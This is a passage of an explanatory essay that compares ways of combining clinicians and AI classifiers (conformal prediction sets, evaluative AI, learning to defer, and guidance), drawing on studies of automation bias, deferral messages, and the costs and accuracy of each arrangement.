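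The sets come from conformal prediction, which is related to the method that ConfGuide uses to drop unlikely conditions. Suppose a hospital will accept sets that miss the right label on 10% of scans (a miss rate $\alpha$ of 0.10). For each of 99 scans with known labels, it computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. It uses the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, every label with a probability of at least 0.15 goes into the set. For a haze that the classifier rates as 0.50 effusion, 0.25 pneumonia, 0.17 atelectasis and 0.08 tumour, the radiologist would choose among the first three.

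A higher $\alpha$ makes the sets shorter and the choice easier, but more sets leave out the right answer, and an expert who must choose from such a set is certain to be wrong. The participants in the experiment were right 76.0% of the time on their own. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the system would help people like them only if they were right on more than 84.4% of the sets that contain the answer ($0.76/0.90$).

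Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez searched for the best $\alpha$ by testing different values on people. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still includes it. This let them use one answer to infer how the same person would have done under many other values of $\alpha$, so they needed far fewer trials. They could not test the assumption directly, but people were indeed more accurate with smaller sets on all but the easiest images.

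In the experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about images in 16 categories. In a strict version they had to choose from the set, while in a lenient version they could also answer "other" and name any label. People were more accurate in the strict version at every competitive value of $\alpha$. People who can leave the set have to judge when the model is wrong, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

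The result is a problem for using prediction sets to keep people in charge. If the set contains one label, the strict version only lets the expert confirm it, so the model has decided the case. Longer sets have the same drawback as ConfGuide's filter. In the example above, a radiologist who knows that her patient has a tumour could not say so.

Prediction sets can also serve only as advice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets with lists that always contain the same number of top labels. People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets in all three tasks, though not always faster than people without help. A conformal set grows when the model is unsure, so its length indicates the model's uncertainty. But it doesn't show which of its labels is most likely, as calibrated probabilities would. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision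 Making* (2025) compares prediction sets with calibrated probabilities and examines how an expert with her own knowledge would reason from a set.

The idea extends to sequences of decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) limits the actions a person can take at each step, and reports that its method ensures that the person performs, on average, at least as well as the person or the AI would alone. Presumably this is because the limits can range from allowing every action to allowing only the AI's choice. The human test used one toy game about fighting wildfires, so the method's benefit elsewhere is unknown.

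### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support should stop recommending answers and defending them. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are considering and points out the evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*. He bases it on research suggesting that experts first think of a few likely answers by intuition and then test them.

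His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, of which the tool highlights three as likely. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists evidence for it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and evidence against it, such as itchiness and an asymmetric shape. She can view the evidence for and against the other diagnoses in the same way before she decides. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) later implemented this idea in working software for skin-cancer images.

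One way to measure such evidence is its *weight*, which for a feature $x_i$ and a hypothesis $k$ is

$$\text{woe}(k \mid x_i) = \log\frac{P(x_i \mid k)}{P(x_i \mid \text{not } k)}$$

The weight is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used these weights in an experiment in which 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence about all three prices. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them.

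| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between people's stated confidence and whether they were right. People with evidence on all three prices did best and took no longer. However, because the model was wrong half the time, the test favoured any design that made people follow it less. Compared with the recommendation, evidence on all prices reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6 points. If those rates stayed the same, it would lead to lower plain accuracy than the recommendation once the model was right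 on more than about 76% of cases. Many medical models are more accurate than that, although doctors are unlikely to behave exactly like online participants pricing houses.

Miller concedes that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes effort. He recommends the approach for important decisions when there is time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

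### Where does guidance become a recommendation?

Evaluative AI is the closest of these designs to guidance, since both describe the case and leave the conclusion to the expert. But evaluative AI ties each piece of evidence to a named answer, marks it as for or against that answer, and lets the expert choose which answers to examine. In SLOG, the text generator determines what the guidance includes.

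Evidence can reveal a model's prediction even when the prediction is hidden. Le and colleagues point out that, if all answers are equally common, a model can predict by adding up the weights of evidence for each answer and choosing the one with the largest total. Their training data had equal numbers of low, medium and high prices, so someone who did the sum could often have worked out the hidden prediction. Evidence can also mislead people as much as a recommendation could. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and every participant chose it without seeing a recommendation, but the correct answer was high.

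Guidance in ordinary language has the same problem. "Consolidation, lower left lobe" describes part of a lung that has filled with fluid or other material. A doctor deciding whether the patient has pneumonia would take it as nearly a diagnosis, even though it does not name a disease.

A phrase describing a scan may carry the same weight of evidence as a predicted diagnosis. In an invented example, a model writes "consolidation" for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of patients without it, so the word is 12 times as likely if the patient has pneumonia. If 10% of patients have the disease, reading it should raise a doctor's estimate from 10% to 57%. A classifier that outputs "pneumonia" for exactly the same scans has the same error rates, so its label alone should raise her estimate by the same amount. The phrase "heart of normal size" would barely change her estimate.

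A list of forbidden words therefore cannot distinguish guidance from recommendations. A better check would be to give another doctor the text without the scan and see how often she arrives at the model's label. If she nearly always does, the text works as a recommendation.

The wording can still matter, because people don't always respond the same way to equivalent information. In the house-price experiment, people who saw evidence on all three prices could often have worked out the model's prediction, but they agreed with its mistakes far less than people who were shown the prediction.

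## Do people over-rely on advice, and do they struggle when left alone?

Advocates of learning to guide say that deferral leads experts to trust the machine's decisions too much and leaves them without help on the hardest cases. Experiments with people can test both claims, but few use a strict deferral system, and much of the evidence on over-trust comes from studies in which people saw a model's recommendation on every case.

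Under strict deferral, the radiologist sees no machine label to anchor on. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the claim that experts over-trust the machine with a diagram that places the expert beside the cases the classifier handles, which makes sense only if she reviews them. Some real systems may well show experts the machine's labels. A hospital might require a radiologist to sign off on the classifier's labels, or the software might attach its tentative label to a deferred scan. For those scans the radiologist is receiving a recommendation, so the evidence on recommendations applies.

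### What wrong suggestions do

For anchoring, Banerjee and colleagues cite Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They model a yes-or-no decision as a weighing of three things: what the person sees in the case ($D$), the AI's output ($a$) and what she believed beforehand. The odds she gives to "yes" are

$$\left(\frac{P(D\mid \text{yes})}{P(D\mid \text{no})}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P(a\mid \text{yes})}{P(a\mid \text{no})}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

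A perfectly rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. A person who anchors on the AI has $\beta$ above 1. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds on an effusion, the scan favors "no effusion" by 5 to 1, and the model's label favors "effusion" by 4 to 1. With $\beta=1$, the odds of an effusion are 4/5, so she answers "no effusion". With $\beta=1.5$, the label counts as 8 to 1, the odds become 8/5, and she answers "effusion".

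Rastogi and colleagues asked people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a class. In the first experiment, with 47 people, the researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions and varied the time allowed. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25.

The second experiment had 479 participants, some of whom worked without the model. On cases where the model was wrong and had low confidence, people without it were right 61.8% of the time, compared with only 37.5% for people who saw its prediction and had the same 25 seconds. But overall accuracy was almost identical, 61.9% without the model and 61.0% with it, because its correct predictions raised accuracy about as much as its wrong ones lowered it.

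The researchers had told participants that the model was 85% accurate, but it was right on only about 60% of the test cases. Participants who believed this had good reason to follow the model, so part of the effect comes from trusting a false figure rather than failing to adjust. A hospital could create the same problem by quoting a vendor's accuracy figure that does not hold for its own patients.

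Professional training does not remove the effect. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists had to assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

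| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm compared with reading alone. According to the review, the figures also should not be applied directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Even so, very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

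A 2025 experiment on brain scans found a stronger protective effect of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI tool that marked suspicious places. On scans where the tool raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the tool and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study had too few readers to show that false alarms don't affect experts.

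An AI tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at the images, so the missing flag seems to have affected their search as well as their final judgement.

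Forming an opinion first does not fully protect people either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In a statistical model of their final answers, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 without time pressure, compared with 0.50 and 0.48 under time pressure. Some movement towards the AI's estimate is sensible if the AI is good, so these weights do not measure error. But the shift under time pressure agrees with what Rastogi and colleagues found.

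Experiments on advice from language models are newer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, gave residents (doctors in specialist training) a numerical risk and a written interpretation. It counted a response as automation bias whenever the resident's answer matched a wrong suggestion. This also counts mistakes the resident would have made alone, so a fair estimate needs a comparison with answers given without advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it is plausible that fluent and confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

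People can also trust a machine too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Rastogi and colleagues saw a possible example. They gave one group extra time only on low-confidence predictions, without explanation. That group agreed with 84% of the confident predictions, compared with about 88% in groups whose time did not depend on confidence. The researchers suspect that the extra time made the model look worse than it was. A radiologist in a deferral system might form the same impression, because she sees only the scans the model defers, and she might then overrule the model too readily if she later reviews its work.

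There is therefore good evidence that experts trust a system too much when it shows them a proposed decision, especially if they are inexperienced or short of time. The same claim is not well supported for strict deferral.

### Hard for the model or hard for people?

A good deferral policy gives experts the cases that are hard for the model but easy for a person. This weakens the other criticism of deferral, that experts get the hardest cases with no help.

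Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recruited 196 people online, each of whom classified 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "airplane". The system delegated an image when it estimated that a person would be more reliable than the classifier. One group knew that the AI had chosen their images. A second group classified images from the same delegated set without knowing this, and a third classified images drawn at random.

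| | Knew about the delegation | Did not know | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The classifier would have been right on only 60% of the images it delegated to the first group, so these images were hard for it and fairly easy for people. The team's overall accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the classifier alone. These figures imply that the system delegated about 17% of the test images. If the people in the third group were as good at that kind of image as the first group, they must have been right on only about 64% of the images the classifier would have kept. The classifier was right on about 79% of those. Deferral here meant that people did not have to judge the images that were harder for them.

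People with delegated images and people with random images saw different images, so the 17-point gap between them does not mean that delegation made anyone better at the task. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater confidence, but they measured confidence after the task, and people who had just classified easier images would naturally feel more confident and satisfied. The two delegated groups are easier to compare, and knowing about the delegation made no significant difference between them.

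Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found nearly the opposite pattern of difficulty. The task was to say whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred photographs whose model scores fell within an uncertain range, about 1% of the total. Volunteers who had labelled such photographs were individually right 96.1% of the time. But when 198 people recruited online looked at 80 deferred photographs, they were right on only 58.4% of those shown without a message about the AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

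The drop partly reflects different people and a deliberately chosen sample, in which the model was right exactly half the time. But the photographs the model got wrong were clearly harder for people too, as when the animal was a tiny figure on the horizon. When people did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had misclassified.

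The criticism therefore holds when the same cases are hard for both the expert and the model, or when the system defers cases based only on the model's uncertainty. It is weaker when the system has learned where the expert does better than the model. Even then, the deferred cases may be harder for the expert than her average case, as they were in the invented example with 1,000 scans.

### Would help from the model be any use?

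Leaving someone unaided is a fault only if the available help would improve her decisions. Bondi and colleagues tested whether it would by varying what they told participants about the deferred photographs. Each participant saw some of these photographs with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over whether people also saw the other message. People relied on the prediction mainly when they were unsure. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction made them 5.1 percentage points more accurate when the model was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would raise accuracy only if the model was right on more than 63% of deferred cases ($8.7/13.8$), and in the experiment it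 was right on 50%.

A deferral system is designed to hand over cases on which the model is relatively weak, so the model's advice on them is often poor. But the classifier in the invented hospital was still right on 75% of the ambiguous scans it deferred, and advice that accurate might well help. Guidance could also help where a label would not, because a model can describe a scan correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

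People are poor judges of when they need help, so letting the expert decide when to ask for it may not work well. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a summary of experiments on classifying images, reports that people who could pass images to an AI passed the wrong ones, even when they tried hard. They often misjudged which images were difficult. Delegation worked best when the AI chose which images to pass to people.

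### What does "the model defers to you" tell the expert?

Developers often estimate a deferral system's accuracy by combining the model's answers with answers people gave earlier without AI. This assumes people answer the same way when they know a model has passed them the case.

In a study by Bondi and colleagues, people were right on 61.9% of photographs when told only that the model had deferred, and on 58.4% when given no message. The researchers think people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They doubt the result would carry over to other datasets or to experts, although two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew the model had deferred.

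The same kind of message did harm in a clinical setting. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on written cases of acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). Its three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), require different treatments, and a patient may have several at once. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six more with it.

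For those six, one group saw the model's score for all three conditions. The other group saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The clinicians made every treatment decision, so the experiment tested withholding some recommendations, not strict deferral. The table covers the conditions on which the system would withhold its prediction.

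| Treatment decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 11 more untreated when the model deferred than when there was no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers" to mean the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones.

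The increase in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. The researchers also report in an appendix that, after collecting the data, they noticed a problem with the selection of cases.

Familiarity with such tools may reduce the harm. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory and had no significance tests, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

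The message therefore helped in one experiment, increased missed treatment in another, and had no clear effect in Hemmer and colleagues' study. The results may differ because of what people saw beside the message. A radiologist who receives a whole scan with no predictions has nothing else on the screen to distract her, but if she sees two predictions and a blank, she has to decide what the blank means. Developers would need to measure the expert's accuracy with the actual screen and wording, and train the deferral policy on those measurements.

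### A day of deferred cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases the expert sees. Suppose 5% of all scans in a hospital show an effusion, but 30% of the deferred scans do. A radiologist sees a haze that is four times as likely with an effusion as without one. The chance of an effusion is about 17% if the scan comes from the ordinary mix and about 63% if it was deferred, so she should read the same haze differently in the two cases. If she keeps the habits she formed on ordinary scans, she will miss effusions. If nobody tells her how common effusions are among deferred scans, she has to learn it from experience.

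Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this kind of change. They took mammograms from routine screening, where cancer is rare, and assembled a set in which half the women had cancer. Radiologists read the set without AI and, at least six weeks later, with it. The researchers could compare these readings with the original screening assessments of the same images, made when the rate of cancer was much lower. This comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of the cancer rate, because a research reading differs from a clinical one in other ways, such as having no consequences for a patient.

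Fatigue is harder to assess from these experiments. Hemmer and colleagues' participants spent about 10 minutes on the task, too short a time to resemble a day of difficult scans. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but those ratings don't measure how tired the clinicians became.

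The effects of lost practice, including practice at reading normal scans, would take even longer to appear. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after endoscopists began using it routinely. They reported that the endoscopists found precancerous growths less often afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or workload.

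The colonoscopy result is also more relevant to assistance than to deferral, because the software marks suspicious places on the video while the endoscopist carries out the whole examination. If her skill declined, it did so despite constant practice, perhaps because she had come to rely on the marks to direct her attention. Guidance on where to look could have the same effect on radiologists.

A hospital that uses deferral could limit these problems by adding some ordinary scans to the radiologist's list without showing her the classifier's labels. She would keep seeing normal chests, and the hospital could check the classifier against her readings, which the labels wouldn't have influenced. However, she would have to read more scans.

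### Guidance faces the same problems

The model of anchoring that Rastogi and colleagues use also covers guidance, because the AI's output $a$ can include more than a predicted label. It can be a sentence such as "haze at the left base", and a radiologist can give that too much weight just as she can a label. The experiments above tested suggested categories, risk scores and marks on images, so it is still unknown how strongly a plain description would anchor her.

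Omissions may be a greater danger. Banerjee and colleagues suggest filtering guidance by the model's own uncertainty to prevent the over-reliance that guidance can cause. If a filter removes an uncertain sentence about the heart, the radiologist sees a report that describes the lungs but not the heart, perhaps with no message that anything was removed. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more conditions when the model withheld its prediction, even though they saw a message saying it had done so.

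Guidance gives the expert help and lets her see the full range of cases, but it leaves her less time for each one than deferral does. If she has five hours for 100 scans, she can spend 3 minutes on each, including the time to read the guidance. If a policy deferred only 30 of them to her, she could spend 10 minutes on each. Since people relied more on the machine when they had less time, guidance could produce more over-reliance than deferral in a hospital that adopts it without adding staff.

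## Which arrangement gives better decisions for the effort it takes?

Guidance takes more of the radiologist's time than deferral, so a hospital needs to know how much more accurate it is. Under deferral, the invented hospital got 924 of its 1,000 scans right, and the radiologist read 300 of them. Suppose the hospital uses guidance instead, so the radiologist reads all 1,000. Her accuracy rises from 94% to 96% on clear scans and from 80% to 86% on ambiguous ones. On context-dependent scans it falls from 85% to 84%, perhaps because text about the image distracts her from the patient's history.

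| Group | Scans | Right under deferral | Right, expert alone | Right, expert with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 679 | 658 | 672 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 160 | 160 | 172 |
| Context-dependent | 100 | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 924 | 903 | 928 |
| Readings | | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Guidance gets 4 more scans right and takes 700 more readings. If each reading counts as $c$ errors, guidance is the better choice when

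$$928 - 1000c > 924 - 300c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \frac{4}{700} \approx 0.0057$$

Guidance is better than deferral with 300 readings only if the hospital is willing to use 175 more readings to avoid one error. If each reading counts as 0.06 errors, as before, guidance scores 868, deferral scores 906, and the model alone scores 884 without using any of the radiologist's time.

In an experiment described below, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) paid companies that supply radiologists between $7.50 and $13.00 per case, and the radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. At those rates, 700 extra readings would take about 33 hours, and each additional correct scan would take about 8 hours and cost between $1,300 and $2,300. That is cheap for avoiding a missed cancer but expensive for avoiding an error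 about a harmless trace of fluid.

The advantage of guidance is also fragile. If guided accuracy on ambiguous scans falls below 84%, deferral gets more scans right, even if we ignore the effort of reading scans. Accuracy on clear scans matters more because there are so many of them. If guided accuracy on those drops from 96% to 95%, the total falls to 921. Guidance therefore has to help the radiologist on clear scans, where she has little room to improve and the model alone is right 97% of the time.

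A hospital can only get these accuracies from experiments with people. Most of the larger experiments show people a model's prediction, so they test recommendations, or something close to them, rather than guidance in the strict sense.

### Radiologists with and without predictions

Agarwal and colleagues, whose working paper first appeared in 2023, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. (Collab-CXR, the dataset described earlier, also has 324 cases and appears to come from this experiment, so the two sets of results are probably not independent evidence.) The radiologists saw each X-ray with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They then gave their own probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

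Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored her against the averaged judgement of five chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. They also took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4.0%.

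The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions.

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief much like the one Rastogi and colleagues used for anchoring. In this model, a perfectly rational reader gives a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's prediction. The radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26, so they relied on the AI too little, the opposite of anchoring. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

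This second mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist alone would put a patient's chance of having it at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, she treats the prediction as new evidence for the condition, and with the weights above, her estimate rises to about 50%. But if both estimates were based on the same haze, she has counted it twice, and the AI's lower figure is if anything a reason to lower her own.

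In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists followed wrong suggestions far too often. Those suggestions included planted errors, whereas Agarwal and colleagues presented a working model's real output as a probability. Experts evidently don't consistently trust machines too much or too little.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should handle each case, weighing the quality of the diagnosis against the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and it was rarely the radiologist with the AI's predictions. Giving radiologists the predictions would be the best choice for many more patients if they combined them correctly with their own judgment.

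This is good evidence for deferral over showing a prediction on every case, but weaker evidence against guidance. A radiologist who sees only "30%" cannot tell which features of the image produced it, whereas "haze at the left base" lets her recognise something she has already taken into account. Whether reading a description makes radiologists less likely to count evidence twice is an open question that this experiment did not address. The benefit from clinical history also suggests a limit to guidance. The history gave radiologists facts that were not in the X-ray, while a guidance model that sees only the X-ray can help only by pointing out what they overlooked.

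### Accuracy and time in a fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both accuracy and time under several policies, so it comes close to the calculation for the invented hospital. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

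In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability on every statement. This allowed the researchers to estimate $V(x)$, the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing a probability of $x$. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The system should therefore pass a statement to a person when

$$V(x) > \max(x,\,1-x)$$

This is the rule for learning to defer with no penalty for using the person's time, except that $V(x)$ describes a person who has seen the AI's output. When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 50% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had copied it. The two accuracy curves crossed where the AI's probability was about 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy was to give people the statements between those values and leave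 the rest to the AI.

In the second stage, each new participant judged statements under five policies. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. Times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| Person decides everything, without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
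| Person decides everything and sees the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, person sees its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

Deferring some statements to an unaided person outperformed assisting a person with every statement, and took little more than a third of the time. Deferral would therefore be the better choice at any price per reading. If a newspaper insists that people make every decision, showing them the AI's probability is clearly worthwhile, because it raised accuracy by 3.5 points and saved a few seconds. Showing the probability as one of three coarse levels worked as well as giving the exact figure.

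Showing people the AI's probability on the deferred statements added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. It also added 4 seconds per statement, at least partly because that policy deferred a wider range of statements. In the invented hospital, guiding the radiologist on only the 300 deferred scans would help much more, raising the total from 924 to 935, because the invented figures assume that guidance helps a lot on ambiguous scans. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's probabilities gave people little information about the statements where its confidence was low.

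According to the table, unaided deferral produces 14 more correct answers per 1,000 statements than the AI alone. This takes about four and a half hours of human work, or 19 minutes for each additional correct answer. Showing the AI's probability on deferred statements would take another 67 minutes and produce 2 more correct answers, if that small gain is real.

People made poor use of the AI's confident predictions mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the accuracy of people who see the AI's probability by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would add only 0.1 points. The radiologists had the reverse problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own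 abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. People also put in less effort when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 0.5, although this had only a modest effect on their accuracy.

A better model changes the balance. The researchers used the same $V(x)$ to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. The table gives their predictions for 5,000 of the statements.

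| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides everything and sees the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixture of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements the best mixture gives to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, leaving every decision to an assisted person was no less accurate than full automation. With the newer model, it would be 3.4 points less accurate. The best mixture would still send people about one statement in seven, but would hardly improve on the AI alone. The figures for the newer model are predictions made without a new test with people, and they assume that people would respond to a probability of 0.9 from it as they did to one from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key,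 so people could probably improve on the AI even less than the table suggests.

The calculations also assume that a message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys, not through its wording or reasons. If that were always true, guidance could do no better than a number carrying the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that the assumption tends to fail when the person and the AI draw on overlapping evidence, and they leave open whether free-form communication with a language model would help more. The overlap in their experiment was small, as people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's after controlling for the true answer (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The evidence overlaps much more when a radiologist and a model look at the same X-ray, so reasons may well help more in radiology than in fact-checking.

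### Averages over many experiments

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that the pattern in the fact-checking study is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, these came from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same team released a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI.

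The newer analysis includes any peer-reviewed experiment in which a person and a generative AI system worked together on a task, provided the researchers measured how well people did both alone and with the AI. The human-AI combination could involve recommendations, explanations, shared drafting or divided work. The analysis excludes simple classifiers and simulated experts, so the SLOG experiment, which used a neural network in place of a radiologist, would not qualify.

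Both analyses express results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
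| Combination compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Most combinations therefore seem to lack complementarity. The agreement between the two analyses is more convincing because they share almost no studies. But the last figure in the 2026 column is based on only 171 results, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI by itself.

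The relevant row depends on what an organisation is free to do. If a doctor has to make every decision, assistance should be compared with people alone, and it gives better results. If the hospital may let the model decide some cases, assistance should be compared with automation, and it usually gives worse results. The fact-checking results fit both rows, since assisted people did better than unaided people and slightly worse than the AI.

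Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger of the two. According to MIT Sloan, the group's 2024 analysis found that combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. These findings are compatible because a weaker performer can gain a lot from a strong AI without the pair outperforming that AI, which it must do to count as complementary.

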